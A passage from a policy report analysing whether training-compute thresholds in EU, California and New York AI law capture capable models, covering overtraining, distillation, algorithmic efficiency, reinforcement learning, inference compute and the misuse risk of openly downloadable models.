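A more recent example is Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that Alibaba released in August 2026. The company's Qwen team compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, a much more expensive model from Anthropic. Qwen3.8-27B scored higher on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use (84.3 against 72.7), but lower on command-line work (73.0 against 78.2) and on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam (30.8 against 40.0). It also scored higher on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks (61.7 against 53.4), but those two scores are not strictly comparable because the team used the officially reported score for Opus and tested its own model on a corrected version of the tasks.

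Independent tests also put the model close to the frontier. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that it scored 52 on an index of nine evaluations by the firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 60, and Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's far larger model of the same generation, scored 58. The smaller model runs on a consumer machine, yet it outscored Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 47.

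These results are good evidence that small models are capable, but much weaker evidence that they are dangerous in the sense the laws use. For instance, none of the benchmarks measures whether a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Still, a regulator would reasonably want to test a model that can write software and operate a computer this well. The practical question is whether a compute threshold would bring such a model to the regulator's attention.

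### Real models and the legal thresholds

The table applies 6ND to the published sizes and token counts of eight models. Alibaba has not published token counts for its Qwen3.8 models, so their rows assume 36 trillion tokens, the amount it used for the Qwen3 models of 2025. The figures cover only pretraining, but the legal totals also include later training.

| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of the states' 10^26 |
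|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 27 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6% |
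| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 69% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 95 billion of 2.4 trillion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 205% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 379% | 38% |

All eight models exceed 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, so even the smallest would normally fall in the EU's lower tier. Some compact models of 2026 used far less compute, such as IMU-1, which took roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

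None of the eight models reaches the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Only Llama 3.1 405B and, on the assumed token count, Qwen3.8-Max exceed 10^25. Qwen3.8-Max would reach 10^25 at about 17.5 trillion tokens, less than half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3, so it probably exceeds that threshold. Qwen3.8-27B would need about 62 trillion tokens, which is less likely but possible.

A model's total size is a poor guide to where it falls relative to a training compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 has about 20 times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but it took less than half the compute to train, because it uses only 37 billion of them for each token and DeepSeek trained it on fewer tokens. Puri calls any model with fewer than 30 billion parameters "low-compute", which is a fair description of the compute needed to run it but can mislead about training. A model just under that size would reach the EU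 threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 56 trillion training tokens. Qwen3-32B would have crossed it with 45% more data.

It is safe to say that much smaller models stay below the thresholds. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, 14 times what Meta used for Llama 3 8B, and more than 2,000 trillion to reach 10^26. Even if a developer could find that much text, the gain would be small. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 208 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as a compute-optimal model trained with only 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

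### Why overtraining brings a model closer to the line

Suppose a developer has exactly 10^25 FLOP to spend. At 20 tokens per parameter, that buys a model with about 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion training tokens. The developer could instead spend it on a 27-billion-parameter model, the size of Qwen3.8-27B, and train that on about 62 trillion tokens. With the same constants, the two compare as follows:

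| | Compute-optimal model | Overtrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 289 billion | 27 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.8 trillion | 61.7 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 2,285 |
| Training compute | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.912 | 1.950 |
| Compute to process one token | 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP | 5.4 × 10^10 FLOP |

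The small model gains less from the additional data than it loses by having fewer parameters. A compute-optimal model with about 112 billion parameters, trained on 2.25 trillion tokens, should reach the same loss of 1.950 with only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Measured by loss, a count of 10^25 FLOP therefore overstates the small model's capability by a factor of nearly seven. In exchange, the small model uses about a tenth as much compute for every token it processes.

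Suppose a regulator chose 10^25 FLOP to catch every model at least as good as the 289-billion-parameter one. A model half that size could reach the same loss with about 15.6 trillion tokens, and a 100-billion-parameter model could do so with about 38 trillion. Training them would take 1.35 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP respectively, both over the threshold. Below about 46 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough to reach that loss. Overtraining therefore would not keep any model of the intended quality under the threshold, though the threshold would also catch some weaker models, such as a 27-billion-parameter model trained on slightly more than 62 trillion tokens.

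The exact penalty for overtraining is uncertain. The formula is based on DeepMind's original experiments, and 62 trillion tokens is more than 120 times the data used in the longest of those runs. The alternative fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* makes the penalty larger. Under that fit, the 27-billion-parameter model would only be about as good as Chinchilla, which took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the count of 10^25 would overstate its capability about seventeenfold. The formula also tends to overestimate the gains at very high ratios of tokens to parameters, which also suggests a larger penalty.

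The figure of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds an optimum of about 10 to 12 on two newer collections of web text, with no clear trend as compute grows. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data. At 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, the best model for 10^25 FLOP would have closer to 400 billion parameters, and the 27-billion-parameter model would be even further from the optimum. None of these uncertainties changes the direction of the effect, because any split of the same compute other than the compute-optimal one gives a higher loss by definition.

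Overtraining does weaken one part of the case for thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators do not need a separate limit on parameters because developers can be expected to choose a near-optimal ratio of parameters to data, so training compute implies the model's size. This assumption fits Chinchilla reasonably well but not most of the models in the table above. Two models trained with the same 10^25 FLOP can differ more than tenfold in size, which affects how many people can afford to run them, and a regulator who looks only at training compute cannot see that difference.

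### Many attempts by a small model

There is an important exception to the finding that overtraining costs capability. When users generate many answers and keep one that works, a small model can make up for its higher loss with more attempts, as Roberts and colleagues found with tiny models. With inference compute held fixed, they write the number of attempts k as:

k = C_inf / 2N

Here C_inf is the compute available for each token of an answer, and each attempt uses 2N of it. In the example above, the 27-billion-parameter model can make about ten attempts for the cost of one by the larger model. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of them is right is:

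1 − (1 − p)^k

If a smaller model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts. The larger model would have to be right 65% of the time on a single attempt to do as well.

That calculation overstates how much repeated attempts help the small model if p is its average over many questions, because some questions are easy and others nearly impossible, and repeated attempts add little in either case. Roberts and colleagues therefore model how the probability of success varies from one question to the next. When they extrapolate from their small models to training budgets of up to 10^25 FLOP, the best choice is still a much smaller and more heavily trained model than Chinchilla's rule would recommend, though this is a very long extrapolation.

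The laws count the compute used for training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate the running of AI models, finds that none of the existing thresholds attaches duties to inference. A developer could therefore train a small model with less than 10^25 FLOP, and its users could make up for its weaker single answers by paying for more attempts. Overtraining makes each attempt cheaper, but the improvement in the final answer comes from the additional inference. The study also cites four techniques, from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold. Overtraining is not among these techniques, which are fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more inference compute than would otherwise be optimal.

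### Hooker's objection

In the best-known academic critique of thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) observes that small models now beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On an open leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker concludes that compute thresholds as governments have written them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

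Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) uses the same evidence to advise policymakers. It warns that a growing number of models far below a threshold may be more capable than models above it, yet receive less oversight. Cohere is an AI developer, and Hooker led its research lab at the time. The examples have remained popular. Dubach (2026), for instance, repeats them in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* when discussing Hooker's later essay *On the slow death of scaling*.

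But these examples compare models by parameter count, while the laws use training compute. BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 8B took nearly twice as much. A small new model that beats BLOOM may therefore have had more training compute, in which case its success isn't evidence against compute as a measure. Parameter counts can also mislead in comparisons between newer models. Alibaba Cloud advertises that Qwen3.6-27B beats the company's earlier 397-billion-parameter model on every major coding benchmark, including by 77.2 to 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified. But the larger model uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, so on the same data it would have taken less compute to train than the smaller one.

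Falcon is a much better example for Hooker. Its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the compute of Llama 3 8B. Overtraining explains part of the reversal, since Meta used over four times as much data, but not all of it. If the two developers had used the same methods and equally good text, the loss formula would predict a clearly lower loss for Falcon (1.930) than for Llama 3 8B (2.022). Something other than the split between parameters and tokens must have more than offset Falcon's advantage.

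Hooker's explanation fits this, since the causes she lists (cleaner data, better architectures, fine-tuning and distillation) can all raise capability with little or no additional training compute. She also argues that small models already learn common patterns well, so additional parameters mostly help with rare ones. If so, size may still matter for some of the risks in the state laws, because expert knowledge about weapons is presumably rare in training text. Her evidence is about methods improving over time, which is a more serious problem for a fixed threshold than overtraining is.

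Hooker's comparisons show that compute is a poor way to rank models from different years. They do not show that any model below a legal threshold outperformed one above it, because Falcon and BLOOM were both below 10^25 FLOP themselves.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They accept that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but they call this natural progress and distinguish it from deliberately cutting compute, which reduces capability. This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are easy to game, and the 10^25 FLOP example supports it. It is less reassuring to a regulator trying to find dangerous models, because a model that falls below the threshold through better algorithms is just as dangerous as one deliberately kept below it.

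Transformer concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but observes that the most advanced language models had consistently used the most training compute. New dangers should therefore appear first in models above a suitably chosen threshold. Regulators could set the threshold between the compute used for the current generation and the next, test every model that crosses it, and raise it if they find nothing dangerous. On this view, it matters little that Llama 3 8B beats Falcon, since neither was at the frontier when Meta released Llama 3.

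Alibaba's models of August 2026 support both sides of the argument. Qwen3.8-Max was clearly ahead of the 27-billion-parameter model in the same family, as Transformer would expect. But the small model had already outperformed the previous flagship, so a capability regulators first find in a large model may be available in a much smaller one a generation later. Transformer explicitly sets that problem aside, saying its proposal is meant to detect when dangerous capabilities first emerge, not to deal with them in the long term.

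## Distillation, better algorithms and added compute after pretraining

Overtraining raises the compute needed to reach a given level of quality, so it cannot explain why Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model outscored the company's previous flagship. Distillation, more efficient training methods and reinforcement learning can all lower the compute counted under a law for a model of a given capability. Letting a finished model reason for longer makes it more capable without adding to that count.

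### How distillation works

In ordinary pretraining, the algorithm compares a model's prediction with the token that actually came next in the text. In distillation, it compares the prediction with that of a stronger model, called the teacher. The model in training is the student, and its loss at each position in the text is:

L = −Σ p_T(a) log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, and p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to it. Suppose a sentence begins "The doctor told her to take two" and the next word is "tablets". Ordinary training shows the model only that word. A teacher might give 50% to "tablets", 30% to "pills" and 10% to "weeks", so the student learns from one sentence how plausible each continuation is. Researchers still disagree about why this helps as much as it does.

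In a simpler method, the developer has the teacher write answers or whole documents and trains the student on them like any other data. This works even if the teacher is available only through a paid service that hides its probabilities. Microsoft trained its small phi-4 model partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that generating synthetic data took compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget.

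Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens to find out when the teacher's probabilities are worth using. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. Better teachers helped up to a point, after which students got worse, because a weak student cannot accurately imitate a much stronger teacher. With a modest number of tokens, students learned more from a teacher than from the text alone, but ordinary training always caught up when there were enough tokens. Distillation can therefore reduce the training a small model needs to get close to the lowest loss possible at its size, but it doesn't remove that limit.

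Whether distillation saves compute depends on what one counts. With the approximations used for 6ND, the total is:

C = 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's tokens, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues find that if a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Distillation does better only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as serving customers or training several students. Large developers often have such a teacher. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from a much larger one, Behemoth. Under a law that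 counts only the student's training, distillation would appear to save compute even when total compute went up.

The experiments measured loss on English web text, so they provide little information about particular skills. DistilBERT, a small language model, is an early example of distillation that was tested on skills. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

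A more relevant case for today's thresholds comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, along with six smaller models made by fine-tuning existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked solutions. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the resulting model solved 47.0%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model trained on them twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.05% of the compute Alibaba had used to pretrain the base model. This result is for math problems, whose answers are easy to check, and may not carry over to other skills.

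### Whose compute counts

The European Commission counts training compute in two ways. For models outside the systemic-risk tier, it counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it uses a broader cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer trains a model on synthetic data that is not public, this total must include the compute used to generate that data, including discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

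The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher in distillation, or to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It also does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. The guidelines do not specifically mention the second term in the formula above, the teacher's predictions for the student's tokens, but the general rule seems to include it.

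California's SB 53 counts the compute used for a developer's later modifications, but its definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation or synthetic data. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments dropped this clause when they adopted California's definitions.

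The differences are large in practice. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which the teacher generated. The company kept only one in ten of the teacher's answers, so the teacher generated 10 trillion tokens in all. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the teacher's answers takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP.

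| Rule | What counts | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, if the teacher's text stays private | Student's training and all the teacher's writing | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 |
| EU, if the company publishes the teacher's text | Student's training | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Below 10^25 |
| California | Student's training | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Below 10^26 |
| New York's version of December 2025 | Cost of the student's training | About $1.3 million | Below $5 million |
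| A rule that also counted the teacher's training | Everything | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Above both thresholds |

The cost in the table is based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations. If New York's earlier version had counted the teacher model's text generation as part of the distillation, the cost would have exceeded $5 million.

In this example, the result under the EU rule depends on whether the company publishes the synthetic data. Publishing would cut its count by 85% but also give competitors the data. The rule is hard to apply when the teacher belongs to another company, because a developer that buys answers from a closed model usually does not know how many parameters the model has and can only guess how much compute the answers took.

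Counting the teacher's training would close this gap, but it would also put many weak or narrow models above 10^26 FLOP, because one frontier teacher can train hundreds of students. New York's original approach avoided part of this problem by setting a separate minimum cost of $5 million for the student. The DeepSeek example suggests that this minimum was too high for the purpose, because fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions would have cost only about a thousand dollars at Heim and Koessler's price.

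### Models that another company modifies

Many companies start from someone else's open-weight model. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk tier and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

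The European Commission made the test relative to the original model's compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed limit would let a company transform a small model but make only minor changes to a large one. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original model's compute takes on the upper tier's duties itself, including notification.

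Suppose company A trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and company B continues the training with another 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. But B has used slightly less than a third of A's compute, so under the indicative test B is not a provider, and A is not responsible for B's changes. If B used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would become a provider. Its cumulative total would include A's compute, because B built on A's parameters, and at 1.1 × 10^25 its model would fall in the upper tier. The two cases differ by 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 5% of the final model's compute.

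California's law leaves a similar gap. If A used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and B added 2.5 × 10^25, the result would be a frontier model, because the definition counts the compute used for later modifications as well as the original run. However, SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model themselves, so neither company would qualify.

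The larger weakness of the one-third test is that a modification's effect on capability is not proportional to the compute it uses. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary by lawyers, reports that some institutions have materially changed an open-weight model's capabilities with small datasets and far less than a third of the original compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning on R1's solutions is an example. The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the test now and says it may change its approach. Such cases would already meet the Commission's underlying standard, a significant change in capabilities, even though they fall below the one-third threshold.

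### How quickly training becomes more efficient

Better architectures, training methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. The usual long-run estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year.

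A newer estimate, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about sixfold a year. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from additional compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the contribution of the recipe itself. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, because Meta had trained all the models in a family in much the same way. The average across three Llama families was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given capability is therefore:

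e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The rate is fourfold a year with Llama 2's value and twentyfold with Llama 3.1's. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50. They excluded distilled models, so any savings from distillation are in addition to the sixfold figure.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis looks at models that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model, and includes gains from training after pretraining. A comment on the analysis objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient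 methods with a great deal of compute, so later models could easily match them with less.

That objection is a good reason not to use the 60-fold figure for progress in the best available methods. It matters less for estimating how soon other developers can reproduce a capability below a threshold, since the first model to reach a capability may well be inefficient. Developers also differ in efficiency at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for the same capability varies by a factor of up to 61 between developers. At that extreme, one company could use 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to achieve what another needs 10^26 FLOP to do. The study, which covers only models without reasoning training, still attributes most progress at the frontier to increases in compute.

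### Why the gains depend on scale

All these yearly rates assume that a new method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find the sources of the total gain of about 22,000-fold that the 2024 study implied between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers first removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Because their effects overlapped, all of them together cut compute 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying the separate savings. Even after adding other studies' estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small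 scale.

They then trained models of several sizes to compare the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling advice to Chinchilla's also saves more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for typical training runs in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. The Transformer contributed 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

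The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had only 29 million parameters. The researchers also ran no experiments on data quality, and their study does not cover reasoning models. But they directly measured the growing gap between the two architectures, which makes a single yearly rate for all scales hard to defend.

Their analysis also shows that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. If developers kept training mixture-of-experts Transformers at ever larger scales without inventing anything new, the models' efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The same models would remain twice as efficient as a standard Transformer at every scale.

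This is only partly reassuring for regulation. It suggests that someone with a few chips gains much less from better algorithms than the headline rates imply. But a company training at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, already uses hundreds of times more compute than the 2023 reference point, so it gets most of the benefit.

### A fixed threshold after three years

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor g each year, then after three years it has fallen by g^3. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

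| Yearly reduction | Basis | Compute needed after three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, for 2012 to 2023 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 37 months |
| 2.7-fold | The 2024 study of 231 models | 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 28 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 15 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI's low figure | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's high figure | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 7 months |

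At the sixfold rate, a capability that initially required California's threshold of training compute would require less than the EU's threshold after 15 months, and less than 5% of it after three years. The highest estimate, in the last row, implies that after three years a single eight-chip machine like the one used for the small IMU-1 model could reproduce today's 10^26 capability in about four days. That seems very unlikely, so a rate measured over two years of rapid catching up probably can't continue for another three.

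Whether legislators should respond by lowering the threshold depends on its purpose. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, argues that a threshold meant to stop catastrophically dangerous models must fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept improving until one consumer chip was enough to train such a model, the paper adds, regulating compute would probably become infeasible. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models would instead have to rise, because training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The EU act defines its upper tier by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that its threshold should rise over time, even as older capabilities become available with less compute.

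Regular updates could handle this if only pretraining improved. The harder problem, as Epoch AI points out, is that developers now spend compute in different ways, and a FLOP can add far more capability in some uses than in others.

### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first prominent example. Epoch AI compares it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably used as its starting point. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not disclosed which base model it used or how much compute the training took, so both are informed guesses. The comparison also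 doesn't separate the effect of the additional training from the effect of using more tokens to answer each question.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case, because its developer described the base model and the training. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024 from 10% to 71% in 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total would be about 4 × 10^24, or 40% of the EU threshold. If another company had downloaded DeepSeek-V3 and given it the same training, the added compute would have been too little to meet the EU's one-third test.

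Reinforcement learning can achieve this because pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs. Pretraining trains the model to predict all kinds of text, but little of that text shows someone solving a hard problem step by step. Reinforcement learning makes successful lines of reasoning more likely, so the model learns habits such as checking its work or starting again after a mistake. The method works best on a strong base model, because the model must already succeed occasionally for there to be anything to reward.

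Training after pretraining can take relatively few operations. Suppose a developer has a 27-billion-parameter model attempt 100,000 problems 64 times each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, and then trains it on the attempts. Each of the 64 billion tokens takes about 2N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on, where N is the number of parameters, for a total of 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This is about 0.2% of the pretraining compute assumed for Qwen3.8-27B earlier.

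The laws count compute used after pretraining, but they give it the same weight as pretraining compute. The formula for pretraining loss also misses the effect of this later compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 scaling study, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

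This gap may narrow as developers use more compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI found in 2025 that this compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. At that rate, it would rise from less than 10% of the total to match pretraining within months. After that, it could grow no faster than the developer's total computing budget, and each further gain would add noticeably to the compute counted toward a threshold. A developer that starts with a strong open-weight model and uses little compute for reinforcement learning would still be far below any threshold.

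The gains also differ between skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four measures of progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused on that setting in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for that test. If the pattern is real, gains that take little compute are most likely where a computer can check the result. That would include finding software vulnerabilities, but not most laboratory work with pathogens.

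### Compute spent when people use the model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. At 2N FLOP per token, a 27-billion-parameter model that answers in 500 tokens uses 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens first, it uses about 100 times as much and is often more accurate. Longer reasoning doesn't change the training total, and even a million tokens spent on one problem would take only about a hundred-millionth of the compute assumed for the model's pretraining.

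Gundlach and colleagues cite a published estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer costs much more. Tools add further capability. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude models better at programming by connecting them to outside tools and data. A regulator that tested only the bare model would underestimate what users can do with it.

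In 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* judged that o1-preview and o1-mini would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, even though the bill was meant to cover the next generation of frontier models.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the fullest version of the argument in a 2025 essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Ord distinguishes between inference compute that customers use after release and inference compute that developers use during training. If most of the growth in inference compute comes after release, a model's capability depends on how much reasoning the customer pays for, and a threshold based on training compute becomes much less meaningful.

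If the growth happens during training, its consequences are harder to predict. A developer can let a model reason at length, train it to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. Ord thinks this could lead to rapid self-improvement, or could just replace pretraining as the main way to scale up. The process is a form of distillation in which the model is its own teacher. An ability that was available only to users who paid for long reasoning becomes built into the parameters, so using it takes little compute. Under the EU guidelines, the developer would have to count the compute used to generate this reasoning, unless it published the text.

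Since then, developers have used inference compute in both ways. The leading models are now reasoning models, and Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since their introduction, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Reasoning may not explain the whole increase, because a separate analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Developers also use models to produce more of their training material. Moonshot, a Chinese company, used models to generate practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and scoring rules.

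Training compute has become a less reliable guide to which model is best. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came from a very large pretraining run, but an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes that OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller Claude model. Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

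## Risks of models that are cheap to run and easy to copy

Two developers could each use 10^25 FLOP to train a model, one with 289 billion parameters that stays on its developer's servers and the other with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. Both models would fall on the same side of a compute threshold. The larger model should be more capable, so a single misuse of it could do more damage, but its developer can refuse customers, watch for abuse and shut the service down. Nobody can take these steps with the smaller model once people have copied it.

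### Severity and reach

The danger from misuse depends on severity, meaning how much harm one use of a model can do, and on reach, meaning how many people can use the model beyond anyone's control. As a rough formula:

Expected harm = R × p × S

The expected harm from attacks using a model is the number of people who can run it without supervision, multiplied by the chance that any one of them uses it for an attack and by the average harm per attack. If one person in 100,000 would attempt an attack, the expected number of attackers is 0.01 among 1,000 unsupervised users and 100 among 10 million. A widely copied model with 10 million users is therefore more dangerous than a model with 1,000, unless the average attack with it does less than a ten-thousandth as much harm.

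The formula assumes that harms add up, which is reasonable for fraud and ordinary hacking. It works poorly for pandemics, because a single virus release could be catastrophic and even a few unsupervised users might be too many. It also leaves out accidents and loss of control, which can happen on a developer's own servers without any outside users.

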